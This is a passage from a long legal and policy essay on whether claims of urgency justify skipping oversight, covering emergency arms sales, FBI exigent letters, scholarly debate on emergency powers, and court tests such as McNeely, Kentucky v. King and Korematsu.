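The 2025 entry is the least certain. It relies on a weak source, Up To Date Daily's *Deterrence Or Drift*, which attributes the declaration to the State Department. Common Dreams' *US Argues 'Emergency' of Iran War Means Israel Needs 20,000+ More Bombs* (2026) reports that, according to The New York Times, the early March 2026 sale was the first time the second Trump administration had formally declared an emergency under the act to sell arms to Israel. The two accounts may differ over which legal power Secretary of State Marco Rubio used in 2025. Even without that entry, presidents used the emergency power at least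 six times between May 2019 and May 2026, compared with three times in the previous four decades.

The case for urgency was stronger in March 2026 than in 2019. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran had struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American bases. A country under missile attack has an immediate use for air defenses. But the packages also included Chinook helicopters for the Emirates and upgrades to fighter jets. According to Mediaite, the administration had never submitted some of the packages to Congress. It therefore had not tested whether the ordinary process was too slow for those sales.

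Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the sale of bombs to Israel "an emergency of the Trump administration's own creation". He argued that the administration had insisted it was fully prepared for the war, and that a rush for munitions a week into it suggested otherwise. Even if he is right, Israel may have been unable to wait for the bombs, since a shortage caused by poor planning is just as pressing as any other. His criticism is about who should bear the consequences of the poor planning, and the emergency certification put some of them on Congress, which lost its chance to review the sale.

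By May 1 a ceasefire had been in effect for more than three weeks, according to Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026). The ceasefire was fragile and interceptor stocks may have been low, so there was a case for replenishing them quickly. The largest sale was $4.01 billion to replenish Qatar's Patriot missiles. Another $2.5 billion was for a battle command system for Kuwait, including generators, vehicles and training equipment, according to The Tribune's *US State Department fast-tracks over $8 bn in arms sales*. It would be surprising if all of that could arrive within weeks.

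The news reports of the 2025 and 2026 sales give no delivery dates, so they do not yet allow the comparison that an inspector general made possible for 2019. The most useful dates would be when the government sent each offer, when the buyer signed it and when the first items arrived.

### Why motive is so hard to prove

The State Department Office of Inspector General found that Pompeo had carried out the certification "in accordance with the requirements" of the act. Cooper welcomed this as the report's principal finding. It meant that the department had produced the required justification and notices. The office expressly declined to judge whether the Iranian threats amounted to an emergency, because the act does not define "emergency" and leaves officials considerable discretion. So the report neither endorsed Pompeo's claim, as Cooper's response might suggest, nor found it to be a sham,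 as Engel said.

The report does contain evidence about motive. Department officials told investigators that they thought congressional review was hindering arms exports. The department had also been approving sales too small to require notice to Congress, including components of precision-guided munitions, while larger sales of similar items were on hold. From January 2017, it approved 4,221 of these smaller sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, worth an estimated $11.2 billion. They were legal, and many may have been uncontroversial. But the sales of bomb components show that the department was willing to work around the holds without an emergency, which makes it more likely that it would have tried to do so in 2019 whatever Iran did. This does not prove that Pompeo's stated reason was a pretext, because he may have wanted for a year to end the holds and also believed in May that the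 danger had become acute.

Investigators requested an interview with Pompeo in late 2019, and in February 2020 he sent a written statement instead, citing his travel schedule. Trump removed the inspector general, Steve Linick, before the report was finished. Pompeo denied that he had arranged the removal because of Linick's investigations, according to Axios' *IG report* (2020). The department redacted parts of the public report, citing executive privilege, although CNN (2020) obtained an unredacted copy. The redactions cover what Pompeo asked his staff to do on May 4, which is among the facts most relevant to why he acted.

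Investigators had greater access at the FBI but did not settle whether urgency was a pretext. They interviewed more than 100 current and former employees, including 31 of the 32 people who had signed exigent letters, and read thousands of documents. The signers said they thought someone else had approved the letters, that they had inherited the practice, or that the companies accepted the letters. One said he feared that "something would blow up in the U.S." if he did not respond aggressively. The inspector general found the excuses unpersuasive, but he agreed with the prosecutors' decision not to bring charges because the evidence was too weak for a criminal case.

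The idea of a pretext also fits many of these letters poorly, because some signers had not decided whether there was an emergency. The claim of an emergency was already printed on the form, and they signed it because their colleagues did. After the inspector general's first findings, the FBI argued that the emergency exception could have justified the letters, but senior officials in the unit and FBI lawyers admitted that they had not relied on it at the time. Their admission rules out the exception as the reason for the practice, though it does not prove bad faith in 2003.

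An inspector general can usually establish more about timing than about motive. If someone kept a record, it can show when officials first knew of the need, whether they tried the emergency route, and whether they completed the paperwork they had promised. The FBI's guidance of March 2007 addressed this dependence on records by requiring agents who used the emergency exception to note in the file what the emergency was, which official had approved the request, and that the company had agreed.

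## Do emergencies call for fewer rules?

The inspector general faulted the FBI for getting telephone records without taking the steps the law required. But some scholars think legal procedure and outside review are themselves a danger in an emergency. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, made that case in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about how courts should treat counterterrorism measures. Their critics answer that people in a hurry need rules more than anyone else.

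### The case for deferring to the executive

Posner and Vermeule open their book *Terror in the Balance* by observing that in a national emergency "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer", a line Ni Aolain quotes in a review with the same title. They think courts are right to defer, and that judges should uphold what the government does in an emergency as long as it has some rational basis.

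Some defenders of executive power argue that when the stakes are high and time is short, "procedural excess can be disastrous", a passage that Stephen Holmes (2009) cites in *In Case of Emergency*, his long reply to them. They also doubt that judges and legislators can help, arguing that both know less about terrorism than the executive's own experts and are prone to the same biases.

A made-up example shows when an emergency would justify less review. Suppose officials plan 100 actions, 20 of which are mistakes. A judge who reviewed them first would stop half of the mistakes, but waiting for the judge would make five good actions come too late. If a good action that comes too late does as much harm as a mistake, review prevents ten harms and causes five, so it is worth having. If an emergency raises the number of late actions to 15 and changes nothing else, review does more harm than good.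 But if haste also doubles the number of mistakes to 40, the judge stops 20 of them, and review is worth having again.

Besides showing that delay does more harm in an emergency, Posner and Vermeule need to show either that officials make few extra mistakes under pressure or that outsiders would not catch them. They claim both. According to a critical review published by the Brennan Center, they hold that executives are no more likely to err in a crisis than at other times, while courts are more likely to. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, they also see little reason to expect that judges or legislators would improve matters on average when the executive does err.

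Even if the argument for judicial deference in emergencies is right on every point, it concerns only how closely a court should examine what the government does. Officials would still have to write the papers and submit them to a judge. The President's Surveillance Program went further than deference, because it ran for almost three years before a judge ruled on any part of it.

### Why nurses read the label twice

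Holmes, a law professor at New York University, starts with an emergency he saw in a hospital. His daughter was in a coma after a fall, and two nurses rushed in to give her blood. One read out the blood type on the bag, and the other the name and blood type on the chart. Then they swapped roles and did it again. They used precious time on this because people under pressure make mistakes, and the wrong blood can kill.

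On this view, urgency is a reason to have rules. Someone with no time to think may freeze, panic or fix on one danger and miss another, and a team without a script may fail to coordinate. Staff can also rehearse a rule in advance, which they can't do with a decision left to the moment. Holmes cites an article in which the surgeon Atul Gawande reports that bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units fell by two-thirds within three months after staff adopted a five-step checklist. This is good evidence that a rule can reduce errors in urgent work, though the setting is very different from counterterrorism.

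Holmes himself explains how defenders of executive discretion can distinguish trauma care from counterterrorism. The question of a patient's blood type has one right answer, and trauma staff face the same problems repeatedly, so they can learn which rules work. Nobody has that kind of experience with terrorists who might get a nuclear weapon. John Yoo, who wrote the first legal opinions for the surveillance program, argued that only the executive could adapt quickly to unforeseen emergencies and that new laws would reduce its flexibility.

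Holmes replies that this confuses novelty with urgency. A bleeding patient is an urgent but familiar problem. The threat of nuclear terrorism is new, but it will probably last for decades, so there is plenty of time to consult people and revise plans. He recommends fixed instructions, such as "always wash your hands", when staff have no time to deliberate, and rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery, when they do. Staff can still improvise under both kinds of rule. For example, nurses who have checked the blood type can try something new for an unusual injury.

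The distinction is a good one and fits the surveillance program well. The threat from al-Qaeda was new to many officials in October 2001, but by the tenth or twentieth renewal they had had plenty of time to get a second opinion.

The hospital analogy shows the value of a protocol but not of outside oversight, because both nurses work for the hospital. A president could adopt every checklist Holmes likes and still object to review by a judge. One of Holmes's own footnotes even supports that objection. It cites an article in which Gawande complained that an outside office responsible for protecting research subjects had outlawed the infection checklist, which was saving lives, for violating patients' right to informed consent.

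Holmes therefore needs a separate reason for involving outsiders, and his reason is that people tend to feign necessity. A man who says he killed someone in self-defense in Central Park at 3 a.m., with no witnesses, may be telling the truth, but the law puts a heavy burden of proof on him because killers have every reason to invent such stories. Officials who say they had no choice deserve similar scrutiny, and Holmes thinks a government that no longer has to give plausible reasons for its actions will soon act without them.

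This also answers the point about expertise. A judge can be useful without knowing more about terrorism than the CIA, because much of the benefit comes from making the CIA explain itself. Holmes argues that even if Posner and Vermeule are right that the executive acting alone does better than a court acting alone, it does not follow that the executive does better alone than when it works with the courts.

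His most telling example concerns Mohammed al-Qahtani, the alleged twentieth hijacker of the September 11 attacks. Senior officials wanted harsher interrogation at Guantánamo to get information that might stop the next attack. But interrogators began to abuse al-Qahtani after he had been held for a year, when his knowledge of al-Qaeda's operations was no longer current. If a judge had required officials to explain why they could not wait, they would have had trouble accounting for that year.

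Posner and Vermeule's point about shared biases is harder to answer. Suppose two nurses each misread one label in 100. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same label only once in 10,000. If the same thing confuses both of them, the second reading adds much less. A judge who is as frightened as the official, and who depends on the official's account of the threat, is like the second nurse in that case. The remedy is to make the reviewer more independent, by giving him other sources of information or having him look again once the panic has passed, though neither is easy when most of the evidence is secret.

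### Practicing the lawful route

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor and author of the book *Thinking in an Emergency*, rejects the assumption that thinking takes time away from acting. In a 2011 interview with The Rumpus, *Emergency Thinking*, she said that governments often make the "spurious claim" that the need for fast action leaves no time for ordinary deliberation. She considers thinking and emergency action "deeply compatible".

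Her examples, according to The Christian Century, include cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mutual aid contracts, Switzerland's system of shelters, and the constitutional limits on going to war. CPR shows most clearly how the thinking can be done before an emergency. A bystander who sees someone collapse has no time to study medicine, but he doesn't need to if he took a course last year. Other people worked out the technique long before, and he practiced it until it became a habit.

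Officials could prepare to follow the law in the same way. In the case of the kidnapped soldiers, they might have more quickly found someone who could approve the surveillance, without any change to FISA, if they had kept a call list, authorized a deputy, and tested both in a drill every few months.

But habit makes people faster at unlawful practices as well as lawful ones. The staff of the FBI's telephone unit, for example, were well practiced at issuing exigent letters.

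Scarry's constitutional example also resembles CPR less than the others do. Congress can rehearse how to meet quickly, but it cannot rehearse its judgment about a particular war. In a Boston Review reply to Scarry, one respondent agreed that speed is often an "excuse" for setting the Constitution aside, but doubted that lack of time was among the main reasons for what had happened. He pointed instead to the steady growth of presidential power since the start of the Cold War. If he is right, practice would speed up the lawful procedure, but it would not make officials more willing to follow it.

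### Emergency powers that expire

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, gives the executive more room than Holmes or Scarry does. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) argues that a democratic government has to act decisively after a terrorist attack, both to calm the public and to prevent a second strike. Ackerman says politicians who insist on every right at all times will lose the argument. He worries more that measures adopted in a panic tend to become permanent, so he proposes allowing them at first and then making them steadily harder to renew.

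| Stage of the emergency | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or up to two weeks if the legislature is not in session | None beyond the executive |
| Next two or three months | Majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60 percent |
| Next two months | 70 percent |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent |

The first row allows for speed by letting the executive act alone, but only until the legislature can meet and consider the matter. The rising thresholds then make the emergency powers harder to prolong. Each vote forces a debate about whether the emergency is still real, and a president who knows he will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use his powers with restraint.

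Ackerman borrows the idea of a strict limit from the Roman Republic, which appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, each for at most six months. None broke that rule. But he thinks an absolute deadline is a mistake. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of ninety days with a single extension of sixty, after which it must end even if the danger continues, and he expects a government in that position to break the law. Israel has the opposite problem. Its legislature can renew a state of emergency each year by a simple majority, and the country has been under one since its creation.

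If Ackerman's schedule had applied to the President's Surveillance Program, Bush would have needed the support of 80 percent of the legislature by May 2002 at the latest. Instead he renewed the program on his own signature until the end of 2006. The comparison is a little unfair, because Ackerman had in mind a publicly declared emergency and powers such as mass detention, and Bush's program was secret. But to deal with secrecy, Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents, and the committees could brief other legislators in secret session before each vote.

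Posner and Vermeule are skeptical of this kind of legislative control. According to Holmes, they think laws passed during an emergency are often a product of the emergency, not a working part of the government's response. That seems right about the first vote, which Ackerman expects to pass easily. He thinks members who support the government early will find it safer to say "enough is enough" later. He cites the ACLU's scorecard for Congress, on which 115 House members agreed with the group at least 80 percent of the time. Only 88 of the 435 members would be needed to block an 80 percent vote. But a position on an ordinary bill is weak evidence of how someone would vote with a new attack in the news, and the 80 percent rule would also let 88 members end measures that the country still needed.

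### A missile that leaves seconds to respond

Posner and Vermeule's argument looks strongest when there is almost no time to act. Pentagon officials used missile scenarios in their 2026 dispute with Anthropic, and a simple version shows why such cases are persuasive.

Suppose a warship's radar picks up a missile 24 kilometers away, flying toward the ship at 300 meters per second. It will hit in 80 seconds. If the crew needs 30 seconds to work out what the object is, and the ship's own missile needs 20 seconds to reach it, the captain has 30 seconds to decide. No judge or legislator could approve the shot in that time, and probably no admiral on shore could either. Even an emergency authorization like FISA's would take too long. Posner and Vermeule would be right to reject a requirement for prior authorization of each shot here.

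The captain may have only 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, but he follows rules of engagement, which are standing instructions about when forces may do so. These might specify how fast an object must be moving, whether he must first try to contact it by radio, and what to do if an airliner is nearby. If the ship sails in six months and an outside review of the rules takes six weeks, there is ample time to review them before it leaves.

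The short window even strengthens the case for reviewing the rules. A captain with an hour to spare could notice that an instruction was foolish and call someone, but with only 30 seconds he will probably follow it. A mistake in the instruction may then kill a planeload of people before anyone can correct it. Holmes made the same point about the nurses.

Defenders of executive discretion can object that an enemy who learned the rules would exploit them, for instance by flying just below the speed at which the crew may fire. This risk is a good reason to keep the rules secret and limit review to people with clearance. They can also object that rules change quickly in wartime, when six weeks would be far too long. The military could put an urgent change into effect at once and submit it for review within days, as Section 702 already allows for surveillance procedures.

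### Where approval in advance fails

Approving rules ahead of time works only if someone has foreseen roughly what will happen. Suppose the object on the radar is a cheap drone that flies slowly, looks like a fishing boat's surveillance aircraft and matches nothing in the instructions. The threat is now both new and urgent, so Holmes's distinction between the two no longer helps, and the captain has to use his judgment. Holmes accepts that people who face an unprecedented threat should drop rules that stop them from responding effectively. A sensible set of rules would allow for this, perhaps by letting the captain defend the ship against any attack he reasonably believes is imminent.

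That freedom may not last long, however. The captain can report what he did the next day, and reviewers can add the drone to the instructions. By the third or fourth such attack, the situation is no longer new, so the reason for leaving it to his judgment is gone.

Broader rules can cover new threats, but they may not limit anybody. "Fire at anything hostile" covers every drone that anyone will ever build, while leaving every important decision to the captain, so approving it would be close to approving nothing. Congress's resolution of September 2001 had a similar defect, because its general words about force left Gonzales room to argue that it covered wiretaps. A narrow rule does limit what officials can do but may miss the next threat, and better drafting can't remove this tradeoff.

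Reviewers can at least check whether a rule limits officials by asking them to name something they might want to do that it would forbid. If nobody can think of an example, the rule is a standing exemption, even if an outsider has signed it.

They should also check which decisions the rule covers. A rule that lets a captain fire without permission at a missile 80 seconds away may be reasonable, but it doesn't justify skipping approval for a warehouse strike he has been planning for two weeks.

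## How do courts test a claim of urgency?

Judges usually hear a claim of urgency months after the event, when the official has had time to prepare his account. They have developed tests, mostly in everyday areas such as drunk driving, truck engines and government purchasing. Some tests compare the time available with the time the lawful procedure would have taken. Others check whether the official caused the urgency, or whether it was his real reason for skipping the procedure.

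### The drunk driver's blood

American police may search without a warrant in exigent circumstances, such as when evidence would disappear before a judge could rule. Blood alcohol is a hard case because the body removes it steadily, so some evidence is lost while an officer seeks a warrant. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), Missouri argued that this made every drunk-driving blood test an emergency.

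A patrolman stopped Tyler McNeely at about two in the morning. McNeely refused a breath test, so the officer took him to a hospital, where a technician drew his blood less than half an hour after the stop. The officer never tried to get a warrant, although he had no reason to think a judge would be unavailable and a prosecutor was on call.

The Supreme Court rejected Missouri's blanket rule and held that judges must look at the facts of each case, and that police must get a warrant if they can do so without seriously weakening the blood test. According to the Court, blood alcohol falls by 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points an hour. McNeely's was 0.154 percent and the legal limit was 0.08, so he would still have been well over the limit after an hour's wait. Experts can also calculate an earlier alcohol level from a later sample. And if one officer drives the suspect to the hospital while another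 applies for the warrant, much of the time spent getting approval doesn't delay the test.

The Court also relied on how quickly police could reach a judge. Most states let officers apply for warrants remotely, for instance by telephone or e-mail. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roberts noted that judges in Utah had issued warrants in as little as five minutes, and that judges in one Kansas county had signed them on iPads in under fifteen.

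Whether there is an emergency therefore depends partly on the government's own equipment. In 2007 Utah's supreme court excused a warrantless blood test, though there would probably have been no emergency if officers could have applied for a warrant remotely. That decision led the state to launch an electronic warrant system in 2008, according to *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025). A government that could speed up approval but doesn't will keep having such emergencies, and it has little reason to improve if courts accept them indefinitely.

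The Supreme Court later moved partway back toward a general rule. In *Mitchell v. Wisconsin* (2019), four justices said that police may almost always test an unconscious driver's blood without a warrant, because such a driver needs urgent medical care and the officers may also have a crash to deal with. This rule still covers a whole category of cases, but one in which officers are likely to be short of time.

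### When the police cause the emergency

In *Kentucky v. King* (2011), police in Lexington followed a drug suspect into an apartment building and lost sight of him. He had gone into one of two apartments, but the officers smelled marijuana at the door of the other, banged on it and announced themselves. They heard movement inside, believed the occupants were destroying evidence and kicked the door in.

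The Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to one, that police may rely on an emergency they provoked, as long as they did not provoke it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to. Police may therefore knock on a door but may not threaten to break it down without legal grounds. The Court ruled this way even though, if the officers had not knocked, the people inside might have had no reason to destroy anything, and the police could have applied for a warrant.

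The Court rejected stricter tests that lower courts had used. Some had asked whether the officers could foresee that their approach would lead to the destruction of evidence, and others whether the officers already had the grounds and the time to get a warrant. The Court replied that police may have good reasons for not applying for a warrant at the first opportunity, such as wanting to speak to the occupants beforehand.

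Justice Ginsburg objected, correctly, that the rule in *King* lets police who have plenty of time to get a warrant knock, listen and break in instead. Needless delay counts against officials under FISA's "due diligence" test, but under *King* the choice not to apply for a warrant does not count against police.

The prosecution still has to prove that the claimed emergency existed. In Kentucky v. King, the U.S. Supreme Court only assumed that there was one and sent the case back to Kentucky. The state's supreme court ruled in 2012 that the prosecution had not shown an emergency, because the noises police heard could have been ordinary movement in an apartment.

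### How long a criminal warrant takes

*McNeely* depended partly on how fast judges can rule on warrant applications, but there was little good evidence of their speed until de Figueiredo and colleagues studied Utah. They obtained records of 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them. Utah's system alerts the judge on duty and records, to the second, when the officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides.

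| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth: at most (min:sec) | Median (min:sec) | Slowest quarter: at least (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Ninety-nine percent of reviews took 91 minutes or less. Of the applications that were not withdrawn, judges approved 93 percent on the first submission and 98 percent eventually.

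These figures count from when the judge opens the application, so they leave out the time the officer spent writing it and waiting for the judge to look at it. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) reported an earlier count of more than 8,400 electronic warrants in Utah in the year from April 2016, and that judges approved over half of them within ten minutes. Those times apparently run from the officer's request, so they may come closer to the whole wait, but they still leave out the writing.

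These times make it hard for police with such a system to claim that they could not get an answer from a judge in time. They are far shorter than the four to six weeks the NSA reported for an ordinary FISA order, although the comparison is not quite fair because a typical Utah affidavit (the officer's sworn statement) is only about a thousand words long and does not have to pass through several agencies and the Attorney General first. Utah's experience shows that judges can respond quickly, but not that a complicated intelligence application could be ready in an hour.

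Very fast review may also be poor review. De Figueiredo and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long an affidavit was and how long the judge spent on it (a correlation of 0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). They estimated that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the affidavits they approved. In one case, a judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime no-knock raid. Reading the whole affidavit, which was nearly 2,700 words long, in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, compared with 238 for the average adult.

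Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that named neither a person nor a place. It let officers seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. Read literally, it covered anyone's phone that fit that description. The mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who had read the warrant would likely have noticed it.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that judges approve everything automatically. Officers learn what judges expect and have good reason to provide it, and an experienced judge may know which paragraphs matter. Some judges in the study approved fewer than 80 percent of applications, while others approved nearly all. Of the applications that judges denied or officers withdrew the first time, about 70 percent later succeeded, so review may help by making officers improve their applications. Nobody knows how many applications should have failed.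 The researchers read 231 approved warrants closely and found several with weak grounds, but they did not estimate an error rate for the whole system.

Utah's courts dispute the findings. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own records showed an average review of about 12 minutes. In the study, a small number of very long reviews raise the average well above the three-minute median, to about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. An average of 12 minutes could therefore still mean that judges spent only a few minutes on most warrants.

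Electronic warrants save officers the trip to the judge. Tech Policy Press' *electronic warrants undermine our rights* argues that the inconvenience of the old process was useful because it discouraged officers from making weak requests. Applications in Utah did rise from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019, although officers also had more digital evidence to ask for and new laws required warrants for more of it. But some judges reviewed applications quickly long before electronic warrants. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

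Several police officers interviewed for the Utah study recalled holding back applications until a judge they preferred came on duty. Judges' shifts last at least a week, so an officer who does this may be willing to wait for days, and he would have trouble telling a court that he had no time to apply.

### Regulations without public comment

Before a US agency issues a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires it to publish a proposal and consider public comments. This is not prior authorization, because the public cannot block the regulation. But agencies often skip this step by claiming urgency, so courts have had to test those claims too. The act lets an agency skip it for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". A claim that there is too little time falls mainly under "impracticable".

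The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, estimated in a 2012 report that between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without first publishing a proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of the major rules and 61 percent of the other rules issued this way, which works out to about 27 percent of all rules in each group.

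That is a lot for an exception, but agencies did not claim an emergency for all of these rules. Good cause also covers minor corrections that nobody would want to comment on, and Congress sometimes sets deadlines that leave no time for comments.

In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it had good cause to issue a rule without prior comment. The agency had announced in 2001 that makers of heavy diesel engines would have to cut nitrogen oxide emissions sharply by 2010. One manufacturer, Navistar, chose a technology that did not meet the standard and relied on credits from earlier, cleaner engines. When the credits were about to run out, the agency issued the rule, which let Navistar keep selling its engines if it paid a penalty. The court found no emergency that justified skipping the comment period. Navistar's problem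 was pressing, but it came from the company's own choices, and its competitors had spent money to comply.

The Supreme Court was more accepting in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). The government had required staff at many health care facilities to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and had skipped public comment so that the rule would take effect before the winter flu season. The challengers pointed out that officials had spent two months preparing the rule, but a majority of the justices did not think that was too long for a 73-page document. This is sensible, because even officials who are working quickly need time to write. The two months would have counted against the government if nobody had been working on the rule.

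In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. He argued in his memorandum that comment was unnecessary when the law required repeal, and that keeping an unlawful regulation was contrary to the public interest. Neither argument depends on how long comment takes. The instruction comes close to a standing exemption for such repeals. It also assumes that the agency is right about the law, which critics would often use their comments to dispute.

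### Buying without competition

US procurement law is unusually clear about emergencies that agencies cause themselves. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, an agency may limit competition when its need is so urgent that delay would seriously injure the government. But it may not use a "lack of advance planning" to justify buying without competition. The Trump administration began rewriting the federal procurement regulations in 2025, but new regulations cannot remove this ban because it is in the statute.

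Congress also limited how long an urgent contract may last. The contract can run only as long as the agency needs to meet the emergency and hold a competition for the next contract, and normally no more than a year.

The GAO, which conducts audits and also rules on complaints from losing bidders, applied the planning rule in wartime. In 2005 it upheld two companies' protests against a no-bid Air Force contract for bilingual advisers to the American-led forces in Iraq. The forces needed the advisers, but the GAO blamed the rush on the Air Force's poor planning.

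A strict rule like this can hurt soldiers who need interpreters and did not cause the delay. One solution is to let the agency buy enough to cover the immediate need and make it hold a competition for the rest. Similarly, if the government let its stocks run low before a war, officials could send the weapons needed that week and submit the rest of the arms sale to Congress in the usual way.

A British ruling shows that a real emergency excuses a government from only some of the rules. In 2020 the government bought protective equipment for hospitals without competitive tenders. It also ran a "high priority lane" for offers referred by ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials. The law allowed direct purchases when they were strictly necessary because of extreme urgency that the buyer had neither foreseen nor caused. Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged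 contracts with suppliers from the lane.

In January 2022 the High Court held that the UK government's "VIP lane" for offers of pandemic protective equipment was unlawful. The pandemic allowed officials to skip a competition, but they still had to treat suppliers equally, and an introduction from a minister did not justify considering an offer sooner. The judge also thought the suppliers would probably have won their contracts anyway because they could deliver so much equipment. Officials had to sort thousands of offers quickly, but they could have done so by quantity and quality, which were more relevant to hospitals than who had recommended the supplier.

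Britain's Procurement Act 2023 kept the condition about fault, so a buyer cannot rely on urgency that it could have foreseen or that resulted from something it did or failed to do. This is much stricter than the rule in *Kentucky v. King*. The difference makes some sense, because a police officer at a door decides in seconds, while a purchasing department can usually see a contract's expiry date a year ahead. Officials who renew a surveillance program every 45 days are in a position much more like the purchasing department's.

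### Was urgency the real reason?

Courts mostly ignore motive when they test for exigent circumstances. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court held that police may enter a home if the facts would lead a reasonable officer to see an emergency, whatever the actual officer's motive. This spares judges from having to determine what the officer was thinking. But an officer who never intended to get a warrant will pass the test if he was in fact short of time.

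In administrative law, courts sometimes go further. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department requested the question only after Ross and his staff had approached it.

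By five votes to four, the Supreme Court rejected the explanation, which it said "seems to have been contrived", because the reason Ross gave did not match the evidence of how he had reached his decision. The majority accepted that officials often have several reasons and need not state all of them, and it did not hold that the question itself was illegal. The Court sent the matter back to Ross's department, which could have tried again with an honest reason.

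A court normally judges an agency on the documents the agency supplies, and looks beyond them only if challengers make a strong showing of bad faith. The challengers in the census case had thousands of pages of additional documents, but people who challenge a secret program rarely have anything comparable.

The government also claimed urgency in the census case. It told the courts that it had to finalize the forms by the end of June 2019, and the Supreme Court took the case before an appeals court had ruled. After losing on June 27, the administration spent two weeks looking for another way to add the question before giving up. This suggests that the deadline was less firm than it had told the judges, although it may have been willing to pay for late printing, which census officials had said was possible.

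The European Convention on Human Rights lets member governments restrict some rights for listed purposes, and Article 18 forbids them to use those restrictions for any other purpose. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that when a government has both proper and improper purposes, it violates Article 18 only if the improper one is predominant.

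Georgian authorities arrested Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, in May 2013 on charges that included abuse of office. The court accepted that they initially detained him mainly to pursue the criminal case, though the prosecution also had political aspects. But by late September the reasons for holding him were no longer sufficient. One night in December, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about the death of an earlier prime minister and the bank accounts of a former president. By nine votes to eight, the court found that getting this information had become the main purpose of his detention.

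The judgment is useful for cases in which an emergency fades because, under its reasoning, the purpose of a long detention can change. A good reason in May does not excuse what officials do in December. Nobody had admitted the change, so the judges inferred it from circumstances. The Georgian government denied that the nighttime meeting had happened, and the prison's video footage no longer existed. The close vote shows how uncertain such inferences can be.

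Suppose the analyst's superior in the captured-laptop case had only six hours and also disliked judicial oversight. He would pass the exigent-circumstances test if six hours really was too short. He would probably also survive a challenge like the one in the census case, because his stated reason was at least one of his real ones. Under *Merabishvili*, a court would ask which motive mattered more, and might find that urgency was his main reason for listening on the first night but no longer was by the thirtieth.

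### Why national security is different

Courts test claims of urgency less strictly when the government cites national security. Judges know less about military threats than the executive does, they often cannot see all the evidence, and they fear the consequences of a mistake.

A year before the census case, the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on travel from several countries, most of them majority-Muslim, in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). The challengers cited his public statements about Muslims as evidence of his real motive. The majority considered the statements, but asked only whether the policy could reasonably be explained by a legitimate concern for security. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion in both cases, but in the census case he compared Ross's explanation with the evidence of why Ross had acted.

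A judge can make a mistake by rejecting a true claim of urgency or by accepting a false one. Wrongly halting an operation during an emergency may cost lives, so courts have good reason to be cautious when asked to do so. That reason is weaker when a court reviews an action that is already over, as in *McNeely* and *King*, because the ruling can no longer delay it. A mistaken ruling can still do harm by letting a guilty person go free or by making officers hesitate in later cases when they should act.

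When a judge accepts a false claim of urgency, the harm falls on the people whom officials search or detain, and officials learn that the excuse works. This mistake is also harder to discover than wrongly rejecting a true claim, because the evidence that a program was unnecessary may stay classified for decades, while an attack that follows a refusal will be public. A judge who worries about blame therefore has more reason to fear refusing than approving, even if both mistakes do equal harm.

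In 1942 the Army removed about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast without individual loyalty hearings. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), partly because the military authorities believed that "time was short".

Justice Murphy, who dissented, checked this claim against the dates, which required no secret information or military expertise. The first exclusion order came nearly four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the last people were removed almost eleven months after it. "Leisure and deliberation seem to have been more of the essence than speed," he wrote. He also noted that early in the war, 112 British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in roughly six months.

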